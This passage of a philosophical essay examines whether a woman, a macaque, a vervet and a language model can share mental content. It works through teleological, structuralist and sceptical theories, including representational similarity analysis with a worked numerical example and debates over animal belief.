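Engineers could train an artificial network to aim a jet of air at flies, and it might react to exactly the same dots as the frog. On Millikan's theory, the network's state would mean *fly* while the frog's means *food*, because food played no part in the network's training. On Neander's theory, the two states could mean the same thing.

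### From detectors to beliefs

David Papineau applied the approach directly to beliefs and desires. He held that the content of a desire is the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and that a belief is true when acting on it would satisfy the desire it works with. Someone who goes to the fridge because she wants food believes that there is food in the fridge, because going there would satisfy her desire only if food were there.

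New desires are a difficulty for Papineau's account. Somebody might be the first person ever to want to wear carrots for horns and dance round a magnolia tree. No past selection favoured that desire, so Papineau has to let people build some contents out of concepts they already have. His critics ask why the belief about the fridge isn't built that way too.

Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu shows how strange the results can be when benefit determines content. The kimu are colour-blind animals until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. These kimu enjoy being in that state, and climb a hill each morning to look at red things. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the state means *red*. A kimu may never have seen a snorf, and will walk into a crowd of them if somebody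 plants a red flag there. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like *fewer snorf this way*. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than enjoying the view, but that reading seems to make it hard to explain why a kimu would follow the red flag.

### Twins and Swampman

On these theories, two systems can be internally identical and still differ in content. Philosophers call the general view externalism. Its best-known support is Putnam's Twin Earth, where people use the word "water" for a liquid that isn't H₂O. *Neurorights versus Externalism about Mental Content* (Rainey, 2025) uses gold instead. Someone who moves to Twin Earth with her gold ring may still think that it is made of the same stuff as the bars in the local vaults. Her belief would have been true on Earth, but it is false on Twin Earth because the bars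 there aren't gold, even though nothing in her head has changed.

The same could happen with leopards. Another planet might have spotted cats that look just like ours but belong to an unrelated species. When a woman there sees one, her brain could match, neuron for neuron, that of an Earth woman seeing a leopard. Her thought would be about the local cats, since those are the animals she has always dealt with. A decoder trained on Earth would wrongly print "a leopard is near" for her.

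Tyler Burge argued that the content of a person's thoughts also depends on how other people use words. In Rainey's version of his example, Donald has gout and believes that he doesn't have arthritis. He is mistaken, because gout is a form of arthritis. In a community that used "arthritis" only for other diseases of the joints, a physically identical Donald would be right.

Davidson described a more extreme case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and kills him, and by chance a molecule-for-molecule copy of him forms from a dead tree. The copy, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and that his words mean nothing. The theories of Dretske, Millikan and Neander have a similar implication for a different reason. No selection or learning shaped Swampman's brain, so its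 parts have no functions. Fodor's theory can give Swampman thoughts at once, because its condition for content concerns what would cause a state, not the state's history. On Shea's account, Swampman would start with no contents and gain them as he learned.

An interpreter who knew only what Swampman does and where he is would have no reason to deny that he has beliefs, and many people agree that he has them. Teleological theorists reply that they are describing the real nature of thought, as chemists describe the real nature of water. A liquid can pass every everyday test for water without being water. The reply is fair, but it means that they must justify the theory by what it explains in other cases, and the dispute over the frog suggests that they haven't done so yet.

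### What internal signals leave open

If externalism is true, researchers cannot tell whether two minds share a content by decoding internal signals alone. Recordings could be identical even though the thoughts are about different animals, or very different when the thoughts are about the same one. Rainey concludes that the brain alone is not enough to identify mental content. He prefers to describe brain decoding as predicting mental states, which researchers can do because they know what people were looking at during the recordings.

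In most human experiments this makes little practical difference, because the volunteers all grew up on Earth among other people, and researchers can take that shared background for granted. They can't when they compare a person, a macaque and a language model.

Chalmers offers two main replies for AI systems. The first is to give the interpreter facts about the system's surroundings as well as its computational states. The second is to restrict interpretation to narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system, as Lewis did with Pierre's belief about Londres. Chalmers suggests using a description such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". The two women would then share the thought that a spotted cat of the local sort is near.

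Narrow content works well for twins because everything inside them matches. It helps less with a woman and a monkey, whose insides differ, because we would still need to know which differences matter. The words "spotted" and "cat" must also get their content from somewhere, and if they get it from history, the problem returns. Chalmers appeals to the role a state plays in inference, which would have to determine content without relying on the outside world.

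*Readout Representation* (Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) makes a more radical proposal that drops causal origins and defines a state as representing whatever a given readout procedure recovers from it. By this definition, if a man sees a rope and reports a snake, his brain state represents a snake. The three leopard printouts would then show that the three states represent the same thing, but only relative to the decoders the researchers chose.

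### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned several of these ideas into tests for language models. In one of her examples, a model wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model represents parts of speech and has misrepresented this one. Harding proposes three conditions under which a pattern of activations represents a property of the input:

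- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe establishes the information condition. If Z is the property, h the activation and L the probe's average prediction error in bits, then

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L.

When nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is one bit. If a probe has an average error of 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about whether a word is a noun or a verb. To test the use condition, researchers must remove this information and see whether the model's performance gets worse.

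*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the conditions to a small network that compares pairs of items. If the items are faces, one internal state tracks whether the two faces have the same expression, and the network uses that state to reach its answer. When the state registers "same" for two faces with different expressions, it is natural to say the network has misrepresented them. But the example assumes from the start that the inputs stand for faces, and the same circuit could compare coins without any internal difference.

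Some philosophers doubt that the third condition belongs on the list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it on the ground that representing and misrepresenting don't by themselves explain why a system succeeds or fails. Chalmers regards it as a test that any theory of content should pass, which seems right. A state whose function is to tell nouns from verbs can fail to do so, so having that function already makes error possible.

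Harding offers her conditions as building blocks rather than a full definition, and she applies them to parts of a system, not to its beliefs. The content they yield also depends on the task the researcher specifies. A model could meet all three conditions for parts of speech, and it would still be an open question whether any of its states is about leopards.

### Degrees of use

Baker and colleagues, who come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, describe three levels at which researchers use the word "representation" rather than choosing one definition. They gradually introduce how a representation is used across the levels, but they deny that a later level is more correct or that each level always contains the next.

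At the level of information, a state represents anything it reliably correlates with, so a person's heart rate represents her excitement. This gives a state too many contents at once. A neuron in the visual cortex could represent an edge in an image, the boundary of an object or a bit of texture. It also means that a state can never misrepresent anything. Someone wearing prism glasses reaches to the wrong side of a cup, although her brain carries as much information about the cup as it did without them.

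At the level of usability, the information must also be relevant to the creature's goals or come in a format that the rest of the system could use. Signals leaving the retina contain enough information to tell a cat from a dog, but extracting it takes much more processing. Researchers often treat success with a linear decoder as a sign that the format is usable. Goals also help with the disjunction problem. If a brain area responded alike to faces and electrical sockets, its state would carry the information *face or socket*, but given the goal of recognising people, its response to a socket would be an error. Researchers have to decide what the goal is, though, because they can't determine it from the recordings alone.

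At the level of actual use, the state must affect later processing or behaviour. Two systems could therefore share information about leopards, in a format both could use, and still do quite different things with it. Even when a state does affect behaviour, what it represents can remain unsettled. Scientists have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, responds to moving dark spots and drives prey capture, but Baker and colleagues note that scientists still debate what it represents.

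### Training in place of evolution

A language model has no evolutionary past, but teleological theories don't require one. They require a process that keeps states because of what those states do, and Dretske and Papineau both accepted learning as such a process. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. If an internal state survives training because it correlated with X, and that correlation reduced errors, a defender of these theories can say that the state has the function of correlating with X.

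Harding observes that tasks are in one respect easier to identify in machines than in animals, because engineers write down what they are optimising. But a modern model is trained first to predict text and then on other objectives. It also learns tasks from examples in a prompt, without any change to its weights, and it is unclear whether that kind of learning can create functions.

Critics can object that when a model is trained to predict text, a state that correlates with leopards reduces errors only by correlating with the words people write about leopards. The frog raises the same problem, with dots in place of words. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an open question whether language models represent facts about real things or only the patterns of words.

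Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière answer that later training can give models tasks that involve the world. If trainers reward true answers about leopards, for instance, training will tend to preserve states that track the facts about leopards. A critic may reply that trainers reward answers they believe to be true, so the states' function might be to track what trainers believe. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen's view is closer to Burge's. They argue that a model's words refer to things because the model belongs to a community of speakers who use the words that way. Their argument concerns the text a model produces and would need to be extended to cover its activations.

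Another objection is that people choose a network's objective, so its functions come from human purposes, like a trackpad's function of moving a cursor. A theory that explains content by function can't rely on functions that already depend on somebody's intentions. The objection seems weaker for internal states than for the model as a whole. Engineers rarely intend any particular activation to mean anything, much as a breeder may select dogs for tracking without knowing about the cells in their noses.

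### The histories behind the printouts

A causal or teleological theorist needs to know how each system came to have its state to judge whether the three leopard printouts indicate a shared content. The woman learned about leopards from pictures, zoos and other people, so her brain state is about leopards even though a film caused it. The model's state may be about leopards, about text, or about what its trainers approve of, depending on which part of its training explains why the state is there.

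*Teleosemantics* (2016) holds that what a wild vervet's call is about depends on how the monkeys that hear it respond: it is about the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. Climbing a tree helps against lions as well as leopards, so the call that prompts it means something like *big ground predator*. The principle of charity gave the same answer, but a teleological theorist would keep it even if most calls were false alarms. So the woman and the vervet can share that much on this view too. Neander's condition might instead give the vervet a content closer to how the animal looks, which the woman's visual system could share but her belief would not.

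The laboratory macaque is harder to classify. If macaques inherit a response to big cats, the photograph may produce a state with the function of warning about them. If they don't, and pictures of leopards have only ever been followed by more pictures, the macaque's visual cortex may represent spots and outlines and carry information about leopards without representing leopards. Researchers could look into this by watching how macaques raised in captivity react to their first big cat.

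## Shared content as the same place in a structure of similarities

Structuralists hold that a mental state has its content through its relations to the system's other states. For example, a captive macaque that has never met a big cat may still group pictures of leopards with pictures of lions and apart from pictures of logs. A structuralist cares about the grouping itself, whereas a causal theorist will want to know how the macaque came to make it. On the structuralist view, two creatures with different senses and different hardware could share a content if their states have matching places in the two arrangements, just as two maps of a country can differ in scale, colour and script and still show the same towns in the same arrangement.

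### Churchland's state spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland based his version of the view, state-space semantics, on the artificial neural networks of the 1980s. At any moment, each unit in a layer of such a network has some level of activity. If the layer has three units, three numbers describe its state, and we can plot them as a point in three-dimensional space. The state of a layer with a thousand units is likewise a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe brain regions the same way, with one dimension for each neuron, and hold that the geometry of the points defines the nature of the representation.

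Training moves the points in the space. The Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026) gives the example of a network that learns to classify faces as male or female. Male faces come to occupy one region and female faces another, with typical faces well inside each region and ambiguous ones near the border. Churchland identifies concepts with such regions. When the network receives a blurred or partly hidden face, its activity can still fall in the right region, which he regards as a simple kind of inference.

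Some evidence supports the view. People largely agree on how similar things are, they recognise a word faster after a related word, and they classify typical members of a category more easily than odd ones. We would expect all of this if the mind stored similar things close together. The blog post argues that the view also fits language models, which would have maps of the patterns in human writing and, through those, some second-hand knowledge of the world.

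### Whose dimensions?

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, the philosophers Fodor and Lepore (1999) repeat three objections they had made against Churchland since 1992. The objections concern a space whose dimensions stand for properties. In Churchland's simplified drawing of a space for faces, for example, one dimension might be the width of the nose.

The choice of dimensions needs some justification. We could locate the typical apple in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, or typical red in a space of fruits. If a space of faces used the weight of the face's owner instead of nose width, its distances would no longer predict which faces look alike.

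The dimensions also need content of their own. We can learn about a face's nose from its position on the nose-width axis only if something makes that axis about noses. If the axis got its content from its place in a further space, we would have to ask what gives the axes of that space their content.

Fodor and Lepore's remaining objection concerns people with different beliefs. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks. Fodor and Lepore argue that Churchland has defined similarity only for concepts in the same space, so he cannot say how similar the two people's concepts of Nebraska are. Nearly any two people differ like this about something, and a woman and a monkey differ far more.

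### Networks trained on colours

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that we can measure the distances between points within each space and compare those distances, without matching the spaces' dimensions. On their proposal, points in two spaces represent the same thing if they stand in the same distance relations to the other points in their own space.

They tested this on 627 colour samples, each of them red, yellow, green, blue or purple, using measurements of the light from each sample at different wavelengths. They presented the samples to small networks in four codes, which they compared to the senses of different species:

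- **Real:** 12 of the measurements, as decimals between 0 and 1.
- **Binary:** the same 12 measurements as eight-digit binary numbers, which makes 96 inputs.
- **Gaussian:** each measurement as a bell-shaped bump of activity across five inputs.
- **Sequential:** no measurements, only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627.

Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each code to name the colour of a sample. Each network had a middle layer of three units between its inputs and its answer. They recorded the middle layer's response to every sample and computed the distance between the responses to each of the 196,251 pairs of samples. They then correlated the distances from one network with those from another. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of distances rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

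Networks that received the same code had correlations above 0.87, and correlations between networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian codes were all above 0.8. But these codes resembled different senses less than it might seem, because the distances between inputs were already correlated across the codes. Those distances matched almost perfectly between the real and Gaussian codes, and those in the binary code had a correlation of about 0.6 with both.

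The sequential code was almost unrelated to the others, which made it a better test. In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell compared it with the real code while varying the size of the middle layer. Networks with one or two middle units failed to learn. Those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with others trained on the same code, but the correlation between networks trained on different codes was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training probably explains the low figure. Still, their evidence of shared content is much stronger for brains of different sizes than for brains with very different senses.

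Some of the agreement in the experiment also came from the training. All the networks learned the same five colour names, and training a network to give one answer to every red sample tends to make it group the reds together. Monkeys aren't taught colour names, and Akbarinia (2025) cites evidence that some primates have no colour categories. However, training on the same task doesn't guarantee a match. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, cites other work in which networks trained on the same task arrived at quite different arrangements.

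### Neurons and meanings

Churchland called these results a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore, and in 1998 he revised his theory to fit them. A point's content now depended on its position "relative to all of the other contentful points" and on its causal relations to stable features of the outside world, and no longer on where it lay along the axes.

The added causal condition matters in the case of the twin planets with look-alike leopards. The two women's brains have identical geometry, so if content were position alone, the women would share the thought that a leopard is near. On Churchland's revised theory they may not, because different animals cause their states.

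Fodor and Lepore replied that Churchland had answered a question about brain states rather than one about content. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, whereas those of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or weight. Laakso and Cottrell had shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar brain states. Fodor and Lepore compared asking how this is possible to asking how jets and diesels can both be engines, and said that neither question has anything in particular to do with meaning. Churchland still needed an argument that similar brain states have similar contents.

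They illustrated the gap with two people's concepts of a rock. Both people place rocks in the same position for hardness, colour and weight. But one person's concept has further dimensions, on which rocks are livelier than turtles and about as abstract as numbers. The concepts match on the three shared dimensions but seem very different.

Comparing distances works better on this example than they allow. If someone considers rocks lively, her points for rocks should lie unusually close to her points for animals, and the comparison will detect this if the test includes some animals. If the test includes only rocks of various weights, the two people's distances may match perfectly. The example shows that the result depends on which items the experimenter chooses, not that distances are irrelevant to content.

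Shea argues that Fodor and Lepore's objection assumes that each unit in the middle layer stands for a separate property. On his theory, clusters of points carry the content. Two networks with different numbers of units can form the same clusters, and each cluster gets its content from the property of the samples that explains the network's success. So a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is good evidence of shared content between networks that learned the same task from the same samples, but a low score is only weak evidence that their contents differ, since two networks could have clusters with the same contents in different arrangements.

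This answers the objection about numbers of neurons, but it reduces the role of structure. We use the distances to decide which states to count together, and the outside world determines what those states are about. Fodor and Lepore had already asked why causes can't give the concept of a dog its content if they can give the redness dimension its content. A structuralist might answer that causes need to fix the content of only a few points, just as a hiker who recognises two hilltops and a church can work out what everything else on an unlabelled map stands for. Nobody has shown how many such points a mind would need.

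### Is similar content enough?

Fodor and Lepore also doubt that similar contents can replace identical ones in explaining behavior. We explain a purchase by saying that the buyer wanted a diamond and believed the stone was a diamond. The explanation fails if she believed only that the stone was similar to a diamond, since imitation diamonds are designed to be similar too. Likewise, a landscape with a tiger can look very much like one without, and an animal needs to tell them apart.

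They add that any two things are similar in some respect. A thought about a cat resembles a thought about a leopard on a mat, because both animals are felines. The thought about the leopard resembles a thought about an explosion, because both are dangerous. It doesn't follow that the thought about the cat resembles the thought about the explosion.

The diamond example is less of a problem for comparisons between minds, because it requires sameness of content only between the buyer's own belief and desire. A structuralist can accept exact sameness within one mind and still say that different minds share contents only to a degree. But then two creatures with similar thoughts may not be right on the same occasions. If a lion is near, a vervet's alarm is correct and a woman's belief that a leopard is near is false, no matter how close their places in the two structures are.

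### The measure worked by hand

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed comparing distances to connect brain recordings, behaviour and computer models. Testing a model against a brain is difficult because no unit of the model obviously corresponds to a particular neuron or spot in a brain scan. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing the distances between pairs of items in the model with the distances between the same pairs in the brain.

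If xᵢₖ is the activity of unit k in response to item i, the distance between the responses to items i and j is

d(i, j) = √[ Σₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)² ].

Suppose system A has two units, system B has three, and both see a leopard, a lion, a log and a rock. A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so these four items give six distances in each system.

| Item | Activity in A | Activity in B |
|---|---|---|
| Leopard | (0, 3) | (0, 3, 4) |
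| Lion | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Log | (4, 3) | (12, 3, 4) |
| Rock | (4, 0) | (12, 0, 0) |

In A, the leopard and the log differ by 4 in the first unit and not at all in the second, so they are 4 apart. In B, the leopard and the rock differ by 12, 3 and 4, so they are √(144 + 9 + 16) = 13 apart. The other distances are calculated the same way.

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
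| Leopard and lion | 3 | 5 |
| Leopard and log | 4 | 12 |
| Leopard and rock | 5 | 13 |
| Lion and log | 5 | 13 |
| Lion and rock | 4 | 12 |
| Log and rock | 3 | 5 |

To correlate the two columns, write a for a distance in A, b for the distance between the same two items in B, and ā and b̄ for the column averages, which are 4 and 10. Then

r = Σ(a − ā)(b − b̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(b − b̄)² ].

The differences from the average are −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1 in A and −5, 2, 3, 3, 2, −5 in B. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 16. The squares add up to 4 in A and 76 in B, so r = 16/√304, or about 0.92. The two systems arrange the items similarly, even though they have different numbers of units and B separates the animals from the objects much more sharply.

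A third system might sort by markings instead, placing the spotted leopard close to a dappled log and the plain lion close to a plain rock. If its distances, in the table's order, are 12, 5, 13, 13, 5 and 12, its correlation with A is only 0.11.

To do the calculation, the experimenter must know which response belongs to which item. She knows this because she showed both systems the same leopard. She could not work it out from the tables in this example alone, because swapping the leopard with the lion and the log with the rock changes none of the distances.

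### People, monkeys and models

*Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (2008) is an early comparison of how people and monkeys respond to the same 92 photographs of objects. It used brain scans of people and recordings from single neurons in monkeys, both from a late stage of the visual system. In both species, animate things formed one group and inanimate things another, and faces and bodies formed smaller groups among the animate things. Similarities between individual pictures within a category also partly matched across the species. Nobody could have compared the signals channel by channel, because scans and electrodes measure different things.

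Researchers can also derive the distances from behaviour. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million judgements from a language model and a model that also processes images. For each judgement, the model picked the odd one out of three objects drawn from a set of 1,854. The researchers summarised the judgements with 66 dimensions, many of them easy to interpret, and the objects clustered much as they do in people's judgements. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested. A model trained on what people write might reproduce human judgements of similarity while having nothing else in common with a human mind, so the result is better evidence of a shared structure than of how either system acquired it.

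### Similar scores from different workings

Suppose one system responds only to fur and another only to legs. Leopards and lions have both, while logs and rocks have neither, so the two systems will produce the same pattern of similarities for these four items. Adding a fur coat and a kitchen table would reveal the difference, because the first system would group the coat with the lion and the second would group the table with the lion. Any set of photographs in which two features occur together can make systems that respond to different features look alike.

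Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakes of this kind could explain why studies comparing primate vision with artificial networks have contradicted each other. A high score shows that two systems arrange the tested items in similar ways, but researchers are wrong to infer from it that the systems use the same mechanism.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that a cash register could add prices in decimal, binary or Roman numerals. The numbers 7 and 8 are neighbours in decimal, but in binary they are 0111 and 1000, which differ in every digit. So two registers could also hold the same prices and always agree on the total, but have very different tables of distances. This is presumably why Laakso and Cottrell's binary code had a correlation of only 0.6 with the real code, although both carried nearly the same measurements.

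The score also depends on the measure. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* says there are far too many competing measures of similarity between neural systems, and asks what it means for two systems to be alike. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing distances pair by pair misses the overall shape of a space, such as whether the points form a ring. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, likewise propose measures that keep some of this shape and discard some of the exact distances. For a structuralist, choosing between measures is a philosophical decision, because it determines which relations give a state its content.

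### Ten scrambled outputs

If relations fix content, we should be able to work out what a state is about from its relations alone. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) claims to have done this for networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network has ten output units, one for each digit. Lässig shuffled the units and tried to work out from their connections which digit each one stood for.

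He computed how similar each output unit's incoming connections were to those of every other output unit, which gave a ten-by-ten table. He then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of the ten units and chose the one that brought the table closest to a reference table. The method identified every output unit correctly in networks trained with dropout, a technique that switches off some units at random during training. In networks trained in the ordinary way, it identified 38%, compared with 10% for guessing, even though both kinds were about equally good at recognising digits.

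Lässig concludes that the relational structure of the dropout networks completely determines what each unit represents. But he made the reference table by averaging five other networks whose output units he had already matched to digits. His alternative method, a decoder trained on 800 networks with known labels, got 75% right for dropout networks and 25% for ordinary ones. Both methods therefore relied on known labels from similar networks. If he had swapped the labels "3" and "8" in all the reference networks, the matching would have worked just as well, but with those two labels reversed.

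He anticipates the objection that his methods are external decoders, and replies that they discover a structure in the networks instead of imposing one. He seems right about the structure, since networks with different random starting points, and even different numbers of middle units, arrive at recognisably similar arrangements. The richness of the arrangement also matters. With only two output units, the method did no better than chance, because the first is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first. Accuracy relative to chance rose steadily as he added units.

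But finding the same position in several networks is different from finding out what it stands for. Lässig acknowledges that he measured how ambiguous the units are once the context is given, which includes the kind of network, the data and what the decoder is meant to identify. He thinks that a universal decoder, trained on many kinds of network, could learn to infer the context too. In support, he reports that a decoder could tell with 99.8% accuracy, from a dropout network's connections, whether the network had been trained on digits or items of clothing. That decoder, too, had been trained on labelled networks. A universal decoder would have more known cases to compare with, but somebody would still have to say what those cases were about, unless the structure of the world itself could supply the match.

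### Where the leopard goes

A structuralist can learn very little from three printouts of "a leopard is near", because each describes a single point in a structure. A decoder could produce the same output for a system that represents leopards as similar to lions and for one that represents them as similar to dappled logs. To compare the woman, the macaque and the language model, researchers would have to present many of the same things to all three, as photographs or in words, and find out which ones each represents as similar to a leopard.

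The woman and the macaque could well share a lot of content by this standard. Their visual systems may group the pictures alike even if the macaque has never learned that leopards are dangerous, a gap that would matter on a teleological theory. The match is likely to be worse for what the woman knows about leopards from books and zoos, since the macaque has nothing in the corresponding places. The language model might match her better there, because its training included much of what people have written about leopards. The woman may therefore share more with the macaque when she looks at a leopard and more with the model when she thinks about one.

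A wild vervet that gives the same alarm call for leopards and lions may have a single region where the woman has two. In that case its state matches her wider category of big ground predators, as charity and natural selection also suggested. But the vervet may tell the two cats apart and still respond to them in the same way. Recordings from its brain might show which is true, since its calls would be the same either way.

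Even a perfect match between two structures of similarities leaves out the woman's attitude, because her representation of a leopard may have much the same neighbours whether she believes that a leopard is near or only imagines it. To say that two creatures share a belief, a structuralist also needs an account of what makes a state a belief, and similarities between leopards, lions and logs don't provide one.

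## The case against exact sharing across kinds

The accounts so far all allow that a woman and a vervet might share a thought about a predator. Sceptics doubt this for several reasons. Davidson denied that animals without language have beliefs at all. Stich thinks there is no exact fact about whether an animal's belief is the same as ours. The philosopher Jacob Beck thinks animals have definite thoughts which our sentences can't express. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli doubts that similar behaviour comes from similar understanding. Egan thinks scientists mention content mainly to make their theories easier to follow. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

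### The dog at the wrong tree

Davidson's best-known example comes from Norman Malcolm, who used it to argue that dogs think. As Davidson retells it, a dog is chasing the neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this, runs on to the oak and rears up against the trunk. Most people would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

Davidson asked what else the dog would have to believe. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight. It is hard to say whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree, or what could settle the question. A creature that thinks of something as a tree must presumably have other beliefs about trees, for instance that they grow or can burn. It could lack any one of these beliefs, but a creature with none of them would hardly be thinking about trees.

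Davidson didn't rest his case on these difficulties. His main argument was:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has a language.
3. So a creature without a language has no beliefs.

Davidson supported the claim about the concept of belief with an example about surprise. A man thinks he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. Davidson held that the man is surprised because he notices that his belief was false, and that he can't notice this without the idea of a belief. As for language, Davidson argued that we learn the difference between how things seem and how they are by talking with other people and comparing our reactions to the same object. He admitted that he didn't know how to show that this was the only way to learn it.

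Surprise may require less than Davidson supposed. When the dog sees the cat in the maple, it may startle and run to that tree. To do this, it has to stop expecting the cat in the oak, but it need not think about its earlier expectation or judge it false.

Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and that Davidson's argument fails on each of them. If the phrase means only an ability to register that the world doesn't match an expectation, animals without language seem to have the concept. If it means understanding that people represent the world and can get it wrong, it is doubtful that every believer has the concept. Many three-year-olds fail simple tests of understanding that another person has a false belief, yet they clearly have beliefs themselves. Roskies concludes that Davidson's premises are all true only if the phrase changes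 meaning between them, in which case the conclusion doesn't follow.

Fellows (2000), in *Animal Belief*, also finds Davidson's argument inadequate but defends its conclusion. He holds that a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones, and a change in its beliefs from a change in the world. If the dog finds no cat in the oak, it would have to be able to consider whether the cat has left or was never there. Fellows thinks this requires thinking about how things might have been, and that such thinking requires language. His argument has a similar weakness to Davidson's, because a creature might have a false belief without being able to consider whether it is false.

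In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen object that arguments of this kind make human belief too intellectual and so set the bar for animals too high (abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *What it means when animals have beliefs*). They propose that belief comes in degrees. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) lists flexible use of information about the world as the first of their four criteria, and counts chimpanzees, scrub jays and crows among the animals that have beliefs.

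Hutto (2013), in *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, takes a position between theirs and Davidson's. He holds that the most basic beliefs, which we have in common with other animals, are attitudes towards situations that don't represent those situations as being any particular way. The dog's attitude to the oak would then be neither true nor false. If Hutto is right, a dog can have beliefs without sharing any content with us, although it becomes harder to say what the dog got wrong.

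### What Fido believes about the bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, imagined a dog, Fido, who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then goes out and paws at the spot. We naturally explain this by saying that Fido wants the bone and believes it is there. We would explain a man's trip to the fridge the same way if he had seen his wife put beer in it.

But it is hard to say exactly what Fido believes. He doesn't know where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale, and a plastic bone coated in flavoured soy protein would fool him. Stich observes that we would hesitate to say a person this ignorant believed anything about bones.

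The philosopher David Armstrong thought that animal psychologists might eventually discover the exact content of a dog's beliefs. Stich replied by supposing that they had discovered every combination of shape, texture and molecules that makes Fido react as he does to bones. We still couldn't say that Fido believes there is an object with those molecules in the yard, because nobody can believe that without knowing some chemistry. A complete list of what triggers Fido's state therefore doesn't give us a sentence that expresses his belief.

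Stich concluded in 1979 that the question of whether animals have beliefs has no answer. Our ordinary notion of belief requires a state that interacts with desires and perception in certain ways and has a content we can state. The beliefs of people we know meet both requirements, but a dog's states meet only the first.

He changed his mind in *A Content Theory of Belief* (1983). There he proposed that someone who says "Fido believes that there is a bone in the yard" is comparing Fido's state with one of her own. She is saying that it resembles the state that would normally lead her to say "There is a bone in the yard". Two states can be alike in three main ways:

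- **Causal pattern:** they have similar causes in perception and similar effects on other mental states and behaviour.
- **Surrounding beliefs:** they belong to similar networks of beliefs.
- **Reference:** the words that would express them refer to the same things. For a dog, which has no words, the nearest equivalent is the history that links its concept to some object or stuff.

Suppose we compare the master's belief that there is a bone in the yard with the mental states of Fido, Rex and a blind neighbour. Rex is a dog that behaves just like Fido but has only ever chewed plastic bones. The neighbour has heard about the bone.

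| Compared with the master | Causal pattern | Surrounding beliefs | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fido | Similar | Different | Same |
| Rex | Similar | Different | Different |
| Blind neighbour | Partly different | Similar | Same |

Like the master, both dogs would dig at the right spot if they saw the burial and wanted the bone. But Rex's concept originated with plastic rather than bone. The blind neighbour knows as much about bones as the master does, but he could never form a belief about this one by seeing it. Stich points out that we usually describe blind people's beliefs in the same words as anyone else's, because the difference in perception seldom matters.

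Which similarity matters depends on why we are asking. If Fido's master wants to know who dug up the roses, it is true to say that Fido thought there was a bone under them, since only the causal pattern matters. If a company wants to know whether dogs can tell real bones from its imitations, the same remark is misleading. Stich concludes that the same sentence about the same animal at the same moment can be true in one conversation and false in another. He compares this to asking whether the Soviet Union was more like Canada or Cuba, where the answer depends on whether the conversation is about climate or politics.

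The same problem arises with people. Stich describes Mrs T, who has lost nearly all her memory but still says that President McKinley was assassinated. She has so few other beliefs that her remark hardly seems to express the belief that he was. But suppose we tell her that her husband is receiving electric shocks, and that the red button will stop them if McKinley was assassinated and the green one will if he wasn't. She rushes to the red button, and it now seems obvious that she believes McKinley was assassinated.

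One objection is that similarity is vague, while many statements about belief are precise. Stich answers that context can make a claim of similarity precise. A visitor to a gallery might call two portraits very similar even though only one sitter wears earrings, but an expert comparing a Rembrandt with a forgery would not call them very similar if they differed in that way.

Stich's account doesn't make the comparison arbitrary, because researchers who say they mean similarity of causal pattern can measure it and be wrong about it. But on his view, they can't discover that one of the three similarities is the real sameness of content. A causal theorist can object that Stich has only described how people talk about beliefs. Stich would partly agree, since he thought that a mature science of the mind would not use the everyday notion of belief.

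### Thoughts that don't fit into sentences

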